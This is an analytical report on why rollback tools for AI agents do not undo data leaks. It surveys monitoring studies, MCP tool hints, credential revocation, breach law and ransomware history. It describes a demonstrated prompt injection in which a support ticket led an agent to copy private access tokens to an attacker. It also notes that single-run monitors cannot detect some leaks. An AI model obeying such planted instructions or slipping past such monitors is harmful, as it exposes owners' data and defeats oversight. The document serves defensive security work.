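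Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor that sees only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can detect any leak of this kind. Each run complies with the policy on its own, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

Nine language models also judged the assistant's actions one step at a time. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three trials, but also in one of 30 harmless control trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17. When the violation was blatant, with an agent forwarding information to an outside recipient, all nine caught it every time from a single run. These scenarios were artificial, but they clearly show the difference between the two kinds of leak. A reviewer with a single log can see that an agent sent 10,000 records to a stranger,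 but can't rule out that confidential information influenced an innocent-looking message.

Comparing runs can indicate a leak where there is none. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task, their first analysis found a statistically significant leak. The raw outputs showed that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions and the analysis had picked up a harmless difference in wording. After correcting this, they found no leaks in 80 runs, which still allows for a true rate of up to 3.7% at 95% confidence.

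Inspecting a tool before the agent uses it may not show whether it will leak data, either. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email tool that sends whatever text the agent gives it. One version of the tool's written instructions specifies a fixed template, while another asks the agent to include a credential. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell the safe version from the leaking one. Li and colleagues instead check each tool call just before it runs, when its actual contents are available. They describe noninterference as a yardstick, "not a property we claim".

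*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents that labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves. The paper proves a form of noninterference for programs in this language. The guarantee requires developers to label data sources correctly and to put a check at every sensitive exit. It also weakens if the agent's plan can declare untrusted data trustworthy, which is how two attacks succeeded in the researchers' tests.

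A simpler option is to enforce a stricter rule whose violation can be detected from a single run, such as forbidding all network writes after the agent has read a confidential file. The system has to block the write before it happens because, as Clarkson and Schneider observe, "the network write can never be undone". But the rule also stops the agent from emailing a legitimate report.

### The argument behind "no irreversible damage"

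Sales pages tend to move quickly from rollback to safety. Katz's announcement of Tilde, for instance, ended with code that was "finally safe to use against real data". Tilde also checked outbound calls, but a promise of safety that rested on rollback alone would need an argument like this:

1. The tool can undo every change to managed state.
2. All serious harm is a change to managed state.
3. Therefore, no serious harm is irreversible.

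The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first, that the tool can undo every change to managed state, often fails in practice because a snapshot has expired or an agent has deleted the backups. A toolmaker can defend this premise by defining managed state as only what the tool can reliably restore. Claude Code's checkpoints, for example, come closer to satisfying it if files changed by shell commands don't count as managed state. But excluded files still matter to the user, so damage to them is serious harm outside managed state, which contradicts the second premise.

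The second premise would be false even if the tool were perfect. A bad stock trade changes E, while the leak of 10,000 customer records changes K. The restore in the records example already works flawlessly, so faster snapshots or longer histories wouldn't help.

Researchers can make the same jump as advertisers. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) hypothesises that wrapping an agent's actions in transactions "can guarantee safety". Yan's formal model has a single variable for the state of the agent's environment, which advances if a command succeeds and reverts if it fails. In tests, the prototype blocked all 20 destructive commands on its list and rolled back all 20 failures that Yan induced.

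These are good results for recoverability, but the tests included no leaks. The prototype starts a rollback when a command reports an error, which a successful upload doesn't do. Yan acknowledges that a web request can't be "un-sent" with a snapshot, and proposes compensating actions such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent had started. Shutting down the server would repair E, but it wouldn't take back data that someone had already downloaded from it. In the conclusion, Yan claims only that the framework "guarantees atomic execution", meaning that each command takes full effect or none. This claim is much closer to what Yan tested than a guarantee of safety would be.

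### Three defences of the claim

If a toolmaker uses "damage" to mean only damage to files, the second premise is true by definition, and the claim may well be correct. But a customer deciding whether to give an agent real personal data has no reason to read the word so narrowly. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, European data protection law recognises harms that include identity theft and people's loss of control over their personal data, neither of which requires any file to change.

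European regulators also treat recovery and leakage as separate questions. The first example in *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), is a ransomware attack "with proper backup and without exfiltration". In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for unlocking them. If there is no backup and the criminals have also taken a copy, the attack is both an availability breach and a confidentiality breach, according to *EDPB guidelines on personal data breach notifications*, a summary by the law firm RPC. A good backup would shorten the availability breach but would not change the confidentiality breach. A toolmaker whose undo feature restores only files can avoid confusion by saying that it restores files.

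Keeping sensitive data out of the sandbox prevents the agent from leaking it, but this protection would be just as strong without rollback. It is also hard to claim that the sandbox contains nothing sensitive while advertising the tool for use on production data, which usually includes information about real customers.

People may also underestimate what an agent can read. UT Austin's list of private data includes access keys, configuration files that contain passwords, email and unreleased source code. A developer may forget that one file in a folder of ordinary code holds the password for the production database. The contents of a sandbox can change during a run, for example when the agent downloads a customer's support ticket to investigate a bug. Finally, facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together, which is the problem that Goguen and Meseguer set aside. A list of delivery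 times reveals little until someone combines it with a list of addresses and works out when people are at home.

Some leaks do less lasting harm than others. An owner can make a leaked access key useless by replacing it, but leaked customer records remain useful to whoever has them.

The available reports can't establish the last defence, which is that a tool that handles deletion removes most of the danger because agents delete data far more often than they leak it. This may be true, but Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports concerned only the misuse of files, so they provide little evidence of how common leaks are in comparison. Lampson's point about missing evidence also applies, because users notice a missing database within minutes but may never learn of a leak.

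Deletions can be much more common than leaks without accounting for most of the expected loss. The expected loss per run is again pD + qL, where the first term covers deletions and the second covers leaks. Suppose, using invented figures, that deletions are 20 times as common as leaks, that a leak causes 20 times as much loss as a deletion, and that rollback cuts the loss from a deletion by 99%.

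| | Deletion | Leak | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 20,000 | |
| Loss without rollback | D = $50,000 | L = $1,000,000 | |
| Expected loss without rollback | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| Expected loss with rollback | $0.50 | $50.00 | $50.50 |

Rollback prevents 99% of the loss from deletions but only 49.5% of the total. Leaks now make up about 99% of what remains, so further improvements to rollback would achieve almost nothing. In general, even a perfect rollback can't remove a larger share of the expected loss than

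pD / (pD + qL).

Different figures could favour the toolmaker. If leaks were ten times rarer, at 1 in 200,000 runs, rollback would cut the expected loss by 90%, from $55.00 to $5.50. This might well be the case for an organisation with little confidential data and a lot of valuable code. Rollback would then be the most important safeguard to buy, though any leaks would still be just as permanent.

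An owner who estimates q from past incidents is likely to set it too low. In the original example, an owner who discovers only one leak in five would estimate the expected loss from leaks at $10 per run, when the true figure is $50.

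## What can be repaired after a leak

Some leaks can be remedied. If an agent pastes a database password into a public bug report, the owner can change the password so that the leaked one no longer works. Security teams routinely do this, so a defender of rollback could fairly object that calling every leak irreversible is an exaggeration.

### Revoking a leaked key

Passwords and access keys are credentials, which a service accepts as proof of who is calling. Revoking a credential makes the service stop accepting it. To rotate a credential, the owner issues a new one, installs it everywhere the old one was used, and then revokes the old one. This is a form of compensation, because the stranger still knows the old key but can no longer use it.

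Revoking a leaked key can repair the leak completely. A key is valuable only for what it opens, so the leak did no harm if nobody used the key before the owner revoked it. Many services log each use of a key, so the owner can often check. The owner cannot check in this way whether anyone has read a leaked customer table, because a stranger can read it without contacting the owner's systems.

But if someone did use the key, revoking it doesn't get back the data they took. In June 2026, attackers used a compromised credential to break into Klue, a company that gathers market intelligence. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a quarterly review from a backup software company, the attackers collected access tokens and stole sales data that Klue managed for its customers, including price quotes. Cancelling the tokens prevents further access through them, but the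 attackers still have the quotes.

One stolen credential may also expose others. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, that collected credentials from the machines they were installed on. Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, says the attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, exposing the secrets stored there. Of 2,349 distinct stolen secrets, more than 1,100 still worked when security researchers analysed them. Revoking only the GitHub token would have shut the attackers out of GitHub, but any database password they had found in a repository would still have worked.

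### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a leaked credential works for whoever has it. It ends when the credential expires or when the owner revokes it, whichever comes first:

W = min(t_life, t_detect + t_revoke).

Here t_life is the credential's remaining lifetime when it leaks, t_detect is the time from the leak until someone notices it, and t_revoke is the time from then until the service stops accepting the credential.

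If an agent leaks a token that a service has just issued for one hour, the window for misuse is one hour, even if nobody ever notices the leak. A leaked permanent key stays usable until someone revokes it, so the window stays open if nobody notices. If someone notices after 30 days and revoking the key takes another two hours, the window is 722 hours. Noticing the leak after three days instead of 30 would shorten that window by about 90%, while revoking the key in two minutes instead of two hours would hardly shorten it.

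Short lifetimes are therefore a good protection against leaks that leave no trace, because they work even if nobody notices the leak. They limit how long an outsider can use a token, but not how much data the outsider can take in that time. The 10,000 customer records in the earlier example come to five megabytes, so a program that is ready to use the token can copy the whole table in four seconds over an ordinary connection of ten megabits per second. The one-hour limit helps most against someone who finds the token later, for instance in an old log file. If the owner keeps a credential out of the sandbox altogether, the agent can't leak it.

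### How long leaked keys go on working

Many owners don't revoke leaked credentials at all. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for them, found 28.65 million new ones on GitHub in 2025, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). When the company retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked in January 2026, after about four years of exposure.

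GitGuardian reports that 77% of credentials found in 2025 still worked, so nearly a quarter had stopped working within about a year. By contrast, the share of credentials from 2022 that still worked fell by only about six percentage points during 2025. Owners who don't revoke a key soon after it leaks apparently tend to leave it active for years.

These figures cover only keys that appeared in public code and worked when GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding credentials, tested them. They leave out keys that a service had already cancelled automatically. Some of the keys that stayed valid may not give access to anything valuable, and GitGuardian warns that a working credential isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Still, a toolmaker who treats key rotation as the fix for leaks is relying on a step that many owners never take.

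The main obstacle to rotating a leaked key is that doing so can break systems that still use the old one. A key may be in build systems, several repositories, packaged software and the settings of outside suppliers. When GitGuardian examined data from nearly 7,000 machines compromised in an attack, it found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. A team that replaces only seven of the eight copies may cause an outage when it revokes the old key, so many teams delay rotation.

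Reverting a file does not disable a key that an agent has committed to a public repository. GitGuardian saw a similar problem with registries, the servers that store packaged software. About 18% of the exposed registries it found became inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the credentials inside them still worked.

Rollback can also undo a key rotation. Suppose a team replaces a database key at noon and then, to fix an unrelated mistake by an agent, restores a configuration file from a snapshot taken at nine that morning. The file contains the old key again, so the application can't connect to the database. If someone reactivates the old key to restore the connection quickly, anyone who obtained it in the leak can use it again.

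### Ranking data by what an owner can repair

Credentials are a special case because they work only if a service accepts them, and the owner can tell that service to reject them. Most other data is useful to anyone who obtains it. The table starts with the data that is easiest to make harmless after a leak.

| Data | Possible repair | What the recipient may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | It expires by itself | Anything taken before it expired |
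| Permanent key | The owner revokes it | Anything taken before that |
| Encrypted file whose key is safe | None needed for now | A copy that may become readable later |
| Information that expires, such as unpublished financial results | The owner waits, or publishes early | Profits from trading on it in the meantime |
| Source code and trade secrets | The owner fixes exposed weaknesses, and a court may restrain a known recipient | Knowledge of how the product works |
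| Personal and health records | People replace card numbers and passwords | Names, birth dates, diagnoses |

An encrypted file comes third because, although a stranger can't read it without the key, the owner can do nothing about the stranger's copy if the key leaks later. The owner can encrypt the original again under a new key, but the old key still opens the old copy. Revocation works for access keys because a service checks them each time they are used, but someone with a decryption key can open the file on their own computer without contacting a service.

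When personal records leak, people who had no part in the leak have to do much of the repair. A company can reset its customers' passwords, but the customers have to replace their bank cards and watch for fraud. Some leaked information, such as a medical diagnosis, can't be replaced the way a password or card can.

A single file often belongs in several rows. A customer's support ticket might contain an access token, a phone number and a description of an illness that explains a late payment. Revoking the token repairs only one part of that leak. An owner deciding what an agent may read should therefore judge a file by the least repairable information in it.

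Whether a leak can be repaired depends on who receives the data as well as what the data is. If an agent emails a health record to the wrong colleague, who reports the mistake and deletes the message, the leak may do no further harm. The record's owner has to take the colleague's word for the deletion, but that may be enough. If the agent posts the same record on a public website, the owner won't know whom to ask to delete their copies.

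### Breach law and technical standards

European law covers both deletion and disclosure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) uses the CIA triad to classify breaches by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Destruction, which the American definition places under integrity, counts here as an availability breach. One incident can fall into all three categories. The guidelines also include incidents that arise from an organisation's own processing, so a breach doesn't require an outside attacker. An agent therefore causes a breach if it wipes a customer table by mistake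 or emails the table to a stranger.

An organisation must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, the organisation must also tell the people affected, so that they can protect themselves. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't need to report.

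A good backup can remove the duty to report a deletion. In one of the EDPB's examples, ransomware encrypts an organisation's data and does nothing else. If the organisation can restore the data from a backup in good time, it needn't tell the authority or the people concerned. In another example, attackers copy personal data from an online service. The organisation must report this if it is likely to have consequences for individuals, and the example includes no exception for backups. In a third example, someone sends the personal data of many students to the wrong mailing list, with more than 1,000 recipients. An agent could easily make the same mistake. The organisation must report it even though it still has all the data.

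The theft of a USB stick holding an encrypted archive of personal data shows the difference between a loss of confidentiality and a loss of availability. The organisation may not have to report the theft if the encryption is strong, the key is safe, and it can restore the data from another copy in good time. It needs both safeguards because the encryption stops the thief from reading the data, while the copy only prevents a lasting loss of access. The organisation must reconsider its decision not to report if the key later leaks or someone finds a flaw in the encryption software.

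The law allows for some repair after a disclosure. An organisation needn't inform the people affected if it acts immediately to make the high risk to them unlikely to materialise. The EDPB gives the example of an organisation that identifies the person who accessed the data and acts before that person can use it. Even then, the EDPB says, the organisation must consider the possible consequences of the disclosure.

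Speed also matters when restoring data. In the EDPB's example, a hospital that loses access to medical records for 30 hours has to inform both the authority and the patients. A rollback that recovers every record may come too late to avoid this duty.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a European Commission proposal to extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk breaches. The change was not yet law on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). It would reduce the number of reports, but restoring a backup would still not undo a leak.

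In the United States, NIST has published separate practical guides for destructive events and data breaches. SP 1800-25 and SP 1800-26, from 2020, cover protecting data integrity against ransomware and other destructive events, while SP 1800-28 and SP 1800-29, from 2024, cover data confidentiality and breaches. Both pairs begin with identifying and protecting an organisation's assets, so some of the work overlaps, but a company that has prepared to recover from destruction still has to work through the confidentiality guides.

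### What happened when ransomware victims had backups

Ransomware is a useful historical comparison because criminals have attacked both the recoverability and the confidentiality of data for money. In 2020 and 2021, most of them pressured victims by encrypting critical systems, but a victim with good backups could restore the files without paying.

Attackers increasingly stole data as well as encrypting it, and some stopped encrypting at all. In early 2021, a group called CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations through Accellion, a file transfer product, and threatened to publish it. Coveware, a Veeam-owned company that helps organisations respond to such attacks, estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that close to 25% of the victims paid. According to Google figures reported in VPN Central's *Google warns ransomware actors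 are shifting tactics as profits fall*, extortion based only on theft grew from about 2% of financially motivated incidents in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025.

Backups were probably only part of the reason attackers turned to stealing data. Encrypting a victim's whole network takes a lot of work and can trigger alarms, while copying files looks much like normal traffic. But even Veeam, which sells backup software, calls backups "irrelevant" to data theft. Attackers stole data in 76% of the cases Coveware handled in the second quarter of 2026.

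Few victims now pay. In that quarter, 19% of Coveware's clients paid, down from 28% at the start of 2024. Among those who had suffered only data theft, 15% paid, the lowest rate on record. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that both rates rose slightly in the third quarter and that nearly 80% of incidents end without payment.

Other responders report similar or higher payment rates, depending on whom they count. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that just under 21% of the security firm GuidePoint's clients in negotiations paid in the third quarter, only about six of 29, compared with 50% a year earlier. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) finds that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid. The gap between that figure and Coveware's 15% for theft alone suggests that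 the type of attack matters, but it may not explain the whole gap because the two companies draw on different groups of victims.

Paying does little to repair a leak, so the low payment rate for theft doesn't show that leaks do little harm. A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it at once, but a victim of theft gets only a promise that the criminals have deleted their copy. Even proof of deletion would cover only one of possibly many copies, and the victim usually still has to notify regulators. Some victims clearly do fear publication. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the average payment rose by 176% in the second quarter, to about $1.9 million, mainly because of a few very large payments over stolen data. A campaign against law firms, which hold their clients' secrets, was a major cause.

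Criminals' promises to delete stolen data or keep an incident quiet have a poor record. When police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid the group in exchange for a promise to delete it. In the Klue case, someone reportedly paid the attackers to delete the data, but a second criminal group had samples of it and the names of the affected companies. In the third quarter of 2026, the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats leaked, revealing the identities of several victims who had paid to keep their incidents quiet. These are only the known cases, and nobody can count the promises that criminals kept. Veeam accepts that paying may lower the risk of publication for a while.

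An agent's accidental leak may be much less serious than any of these, because the recipient may have no interest in the data. Ransomware is therefore better evidence of what backups can repair than of how much harm a typical leak does.

Attackers also still encrypt data. Sophos found that they succeeded in doing so in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier. Coveware expects that some groups may go back to disrupting systems, since so few victims will pay to keep stolen data from being published. A good backup is still the best thing a victim can have against encryption and disruption.

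## Why "read-only" and "reversible" do not mean harmless

A common way to supervise an agent is to sort its actions by how easily they can be undone. The agent can read whatever it needs without asking and make reversible changes if it logs them, but it needs a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. This rule saves people's attention for the mistakes that are hardest to repair. It works well against deletion, because reading data doesn't delete it.

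A rule that judges each action by what it changes works less well against leaks. An agent has to read a customer table before it can leak it, and the rule allows reading because it changes nothing. Sending the data out can look like reading too. To fetch a web page, an agent sends a request to the server that hosts it, and that request can contain text the agent chose, such as a search term. If the text includes a customer's record, whoever runs the server now has it. The owner's files are unchanged, so the rule would treat both steps as harmless.

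### Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches email, and the client is the application that calls them for the agent. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach hints to each tool to help the client decide how to treat it. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains the four hints about a tool's behaviour:

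| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

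Clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool automatically but ask before running a destructive one. A client that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive and open-world, but clients vary in how strictly they do this.

The read-only and destructive hints don't cover confidentiality. A tool that searches email can accurately be labeled read-only, even though it gives the agent access to private messages. A tool that sends email could accurately be labeled non-destructive because it only adds a message, but it can send a file to anyone.

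The open-world hint, which marks tools that interact with outside systems, comes closer. A web search tool is open-world, while a tool that stores the agent's own notes is not. But the hint doesn't indicate what data the tool might send, and the suggested check of the tool's output covers only incoming data. Depending on where the server runs, "outside" can also mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's computer. And a closed-world tool can still leak data if it writes to a place that outsiders can read.

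The hints may also be false, since a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. When the project was considering the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use information it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the project told clients not to rely on hints from untrusted servers. It also warns that a guarantee against exfiltration is "a job for network controls or sandboxing, not a boolean hint".

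Even accurate hints describe only one tool at a time. A tool that searches email is much riskier in a session that also has a tool for posting on the web, and users often combine tools from several servers. A technology newsletter reader quoted by the project suggested labelling tools that read private data, process untrusted content or can send data out, so that the client never allows all three in the same run. Contributors have proposed several new hints along these lines, including a set from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

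None of them were in the specification as of its 28 July 2026 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists more than 20 changes in that revision, but none to the hints. The revised schema still has the same four hints, with the same defaults. A server therefore has no standard hint to signal to a client that a tool reads private data or could send it to an outsider.

### What read-only mode would have stopped at Supabase

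In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated a leak through the MCP server of Supabase, a company that provides PostgreSQL databases. An attacker who was a customer filed a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A developer then asked the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent followed the instructions in the ticket, read a private table of access tokens, and added its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read.

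This was a demonstration, and Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. Supabase also disputes that MCP bypasses its row-level security, the rules that set which rows each user may see, but accepts that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges than an ordinary user.

The agent added a single message and deleted nothing. Under the common rule, this would be a reversible write that needed only a log entry. Deleting the message would return the table to its earlier state, but the attacker would still have the tokens.

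Supabase offers a read-only mode that runs the agent's queries as a database user that can't write and disables the server's other tools for making changes. The table below shows how this mode would have affected the demonstration.

| Step | With read-only mode |
|---|---|
| The agent follows the instructions in the ticket | Still possible |
| The agent reads the private tokens | Still possible, if the read-only user can see that table |
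| The agent writes the tokens into the ticket | Blocked |
| The agent sends the tokens through another tool | Still possible, if the session has one |

Read-only mode would therefore have stopped this leak by blocking the only way to send the data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that the Supabase server could supply all three by itself, and that read-only mode removes the way to send data out. But a developer who also connected an email tool would restore it. Willison still saw "enormous risk" in giving an agent read-only access to a database.

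At the time, Supabase's documentation recommended the mode to "prevent the agent from making unintended changes to your database". That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't address leaks. Willison urged the company to be much more explicit about them. In the September article, Supabase wrote that most people worry about a model deleting or modifying their data, but that prompt injection "remains the number one concern" even in read-only mode. Supabase still recommends read-only mode by default in the server's setup instructions and describes it as a way to prevent writes, though it also directs users to a separate page on security risks.

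Supabase also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions in the results, and it experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use a development database or anonymised data instead. It also lists a database branch as a safer option, but a branch protects confidentiality only if it leaves out the real customer data.

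### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a more detailed scale than the MCP hints. They sort each tool call into one of five classes, from R0 to R4, according to what it would take to recover if the call did what the agent requested. Each class comes with a suggested policy. The examples in this table are real tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database system:

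| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act freely | Viewing changes before a Git commit |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Making a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Creating a database table |
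| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Resetting Git's list of changes to commit |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without a person's authorisation | Running any write query on a database |

A call belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions for exact restoration:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state, from a version history or from a copy it made before the call.
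- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might meet the first condition but neither of the others. The last condition matters most for leaks because it makes confidentiality part of the definition of reversibility. Most rollback tools check only whether they can restore the files.

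Intentionally delivering content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An organisation can lower the class of some other actions, for instance by saving a copy of a private file before the agent edits it, but no saved copy can lower the class of a disclosure. If the software can't confirm that the file was copied, the edit keeps its original class.

The rule is less clear for disclosures that are side effects. When an action changes something and also notifies people, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by how easily someone could reverse the change. For example, closing a task in a project tracker might be easy to reverse, even if the tracker has already emailed the task's title to a contractor. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

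The classifier also depends on people to describe the tools correctly. The message in the Supabase demonstration was a disclosure because a customer could read it, but a command to add a row doesn't show who can read the table. As a precaution, the classifier puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4.

### Where the classes and the hints disagree

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 of them (62%) in R0 and 115 (21%) in R4. Only 31 tools, about 6%, are in R1, the class that best fits a promise of rollback. The registry is still a draft, which they prepared with help from AI, and its figures don't show how often agents use each tool.

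They could check the MCP hints for 481 of the tools, and they translated those hints into classes to compare the two systems. A read-only tool became R0. Any other open-world tool became R4, and any other closed-world tool became R1 or R3 depending on whether it was destructive.

The result differed from the registry for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints gave a stricter class for 85 tools and a more lenient one for 33. Ten tools were R0 according to the hints but R4 in the registry, so a client that trusted the hints could run them without asking. Some disagreement was inevitable, since no combination of hints translates to R2, which covers actions such as refundable payments.

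If a client asked for approval for tools at R2 or above, 20 tools would need approval under the registry but not under the hints, and 41 would need it under the hints but not under the registry. Relying on the hints could therefore mean both more interruptions and less protection. But this assumes that the registry is right, and the evidence for that is weak.

To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The ratings were not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the study and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools.

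Even so, the disagreements suggest that "restorable" is a much harder label to defend than "irreversible". Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class but left 30 of the 34 R4 tools where they were. Some of this may come from how the reviewer treated people who might see a change before someone reversed it.

### Tests of file, Git and database recovery

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the recovery methods. In the file tests, an agent edited a file, and in some cases a colleague edited it afterwards. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file always removed the agent's edit, but it also always erased the colleague's work. A more careful method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the problem to a person. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but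 left the problem to a person when both had changed the same line.

Git's documented way to undo a commit, a soft reset, restored everything the researchers measured after an ordinary commit. But if the commit completed a merge, the reset lost the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. The R1 label for making a commit is therefore correct only under certain conditions.

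In SQLite, the agent's tool created a table, and the researchers reversed the change by deleting the table. This restored the database if the table was simple, but deleting a table with automatic row numbering left an empty internal table behind. If someone had added a row before the deletion, that row was erased too. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would not have detected the loss.

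The tool for write queries committed its changes before it returned, so the database's rollback command could not undo them. The researchers could still reverse a change with a new query if they had recorded the old values. They wrote this query to do nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

Recovery can depend on the user's browser. When the researchers closed a tab containing unsaved text and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. A registry that assigns "close a tab" a single class will therefore be wrong for some users.

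These tests were small and used artificial data, mostly with two to four variants of each case, and they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They also involved no outsiders who might have seen the changes, so they are evidence only about recovery.

### A guard that considers what the agent has already read

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard, which addresses leaks by tracking earlier events in a session. Once the agent has read data, the guard assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on the owner's allowlist. For example, fetching a weather forecast at the start of a session is an R0 call, but after the agent has read the customer table, the same fetch needs a person's approval.

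This resembles Clarkson and Schneider's example rule, which forbids writing to the network after reading a file. The guard is more flexible because a person can approve a legitimate request. It also works without detecting whether a request contains confidential data, which would be difficult if the agent had summarised or encoded it.

To test the guard, the researchers applied it to 2,158 recorded agent runs from two existing benchmarks. In 949 runs, the benchmark had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The other 1,209 were benign. The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the success to a particular action. They then counted how often each rule would have paused the agent for approval:

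| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in the benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause writes, let reads run | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web fetches treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard paused all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the read/write rule, and added only nine pauses to the benign runs. But its entire advantage came from treating web fetches as possible leaks. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reads, the guard did no better than the read/write rule. Treating a fetch as a possible leak is reasonable because it can carry data out, though it can also simply load a page. The test gives good reason to examine tools that appear read-only, but it doesn't show that the guard would stop every attack.

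All 11 extra cases came from tasks that simulated the workplace chat application Slack. In the benign runs of those tasks, the guard also paused the agent more often, 47 times compared with 34 for the read/write rule, an increase of 38%. In a group of office tasks, it paused the agent 24 times compared with 28 for the read/write rule, so the net increase was nine pauses. Most of the benign runs were customer-service conversations, in which the guard and the read/write rule paused the agent equally often. The overall increase of about 0.5% would therefore be a poor guide for a team whose agents often browse the web.

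The nine extra pauses are also a small share of the interruptions. Of the 770 benign runs in which the agent originally completed its task, only 119 would have had no pauses under the guard and 118 under the read/write rule. Either rule would have interrupted about 85% of these runs at least once, often enough to tire the people who approve the requests. When the researchers let the agent add to certain private files after saving a copy, the number of pauses in benign runs fell by only one.

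All the recorded runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Today's models are much newer and may respond differently to hostile instructions. The researchers didn't rerun the agents with the guard in place. A pause protects data only if the person refuses the request, and the recordings can't show what people would have done or how the agent would have continued.

The test also used an empty allowlist, so no destination was exempt. In real use, an organisation would have to allow some destinations or accept many more pauses. The guard would not raise a request to R4 if all the request's destinations were on the list.

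### Deletion and exfiltration in lists of AI risks

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists data destruction and data exfiltration separately in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers attackers who use an agent's tools to destroy data and interrupt services. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers attackers who use an apparently legitimate action, such as sending an email or updating a customer record, to leak sensitive information.

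The exfiltration entry refers to tools that can perform "write operations". Sending an email clearly counts, but a security team might classify a web fetch as a read and leave it out, just as the common approval rule does. Both entries also describe attackers, so neither covers an agent that deletes or leaks data by mistake.

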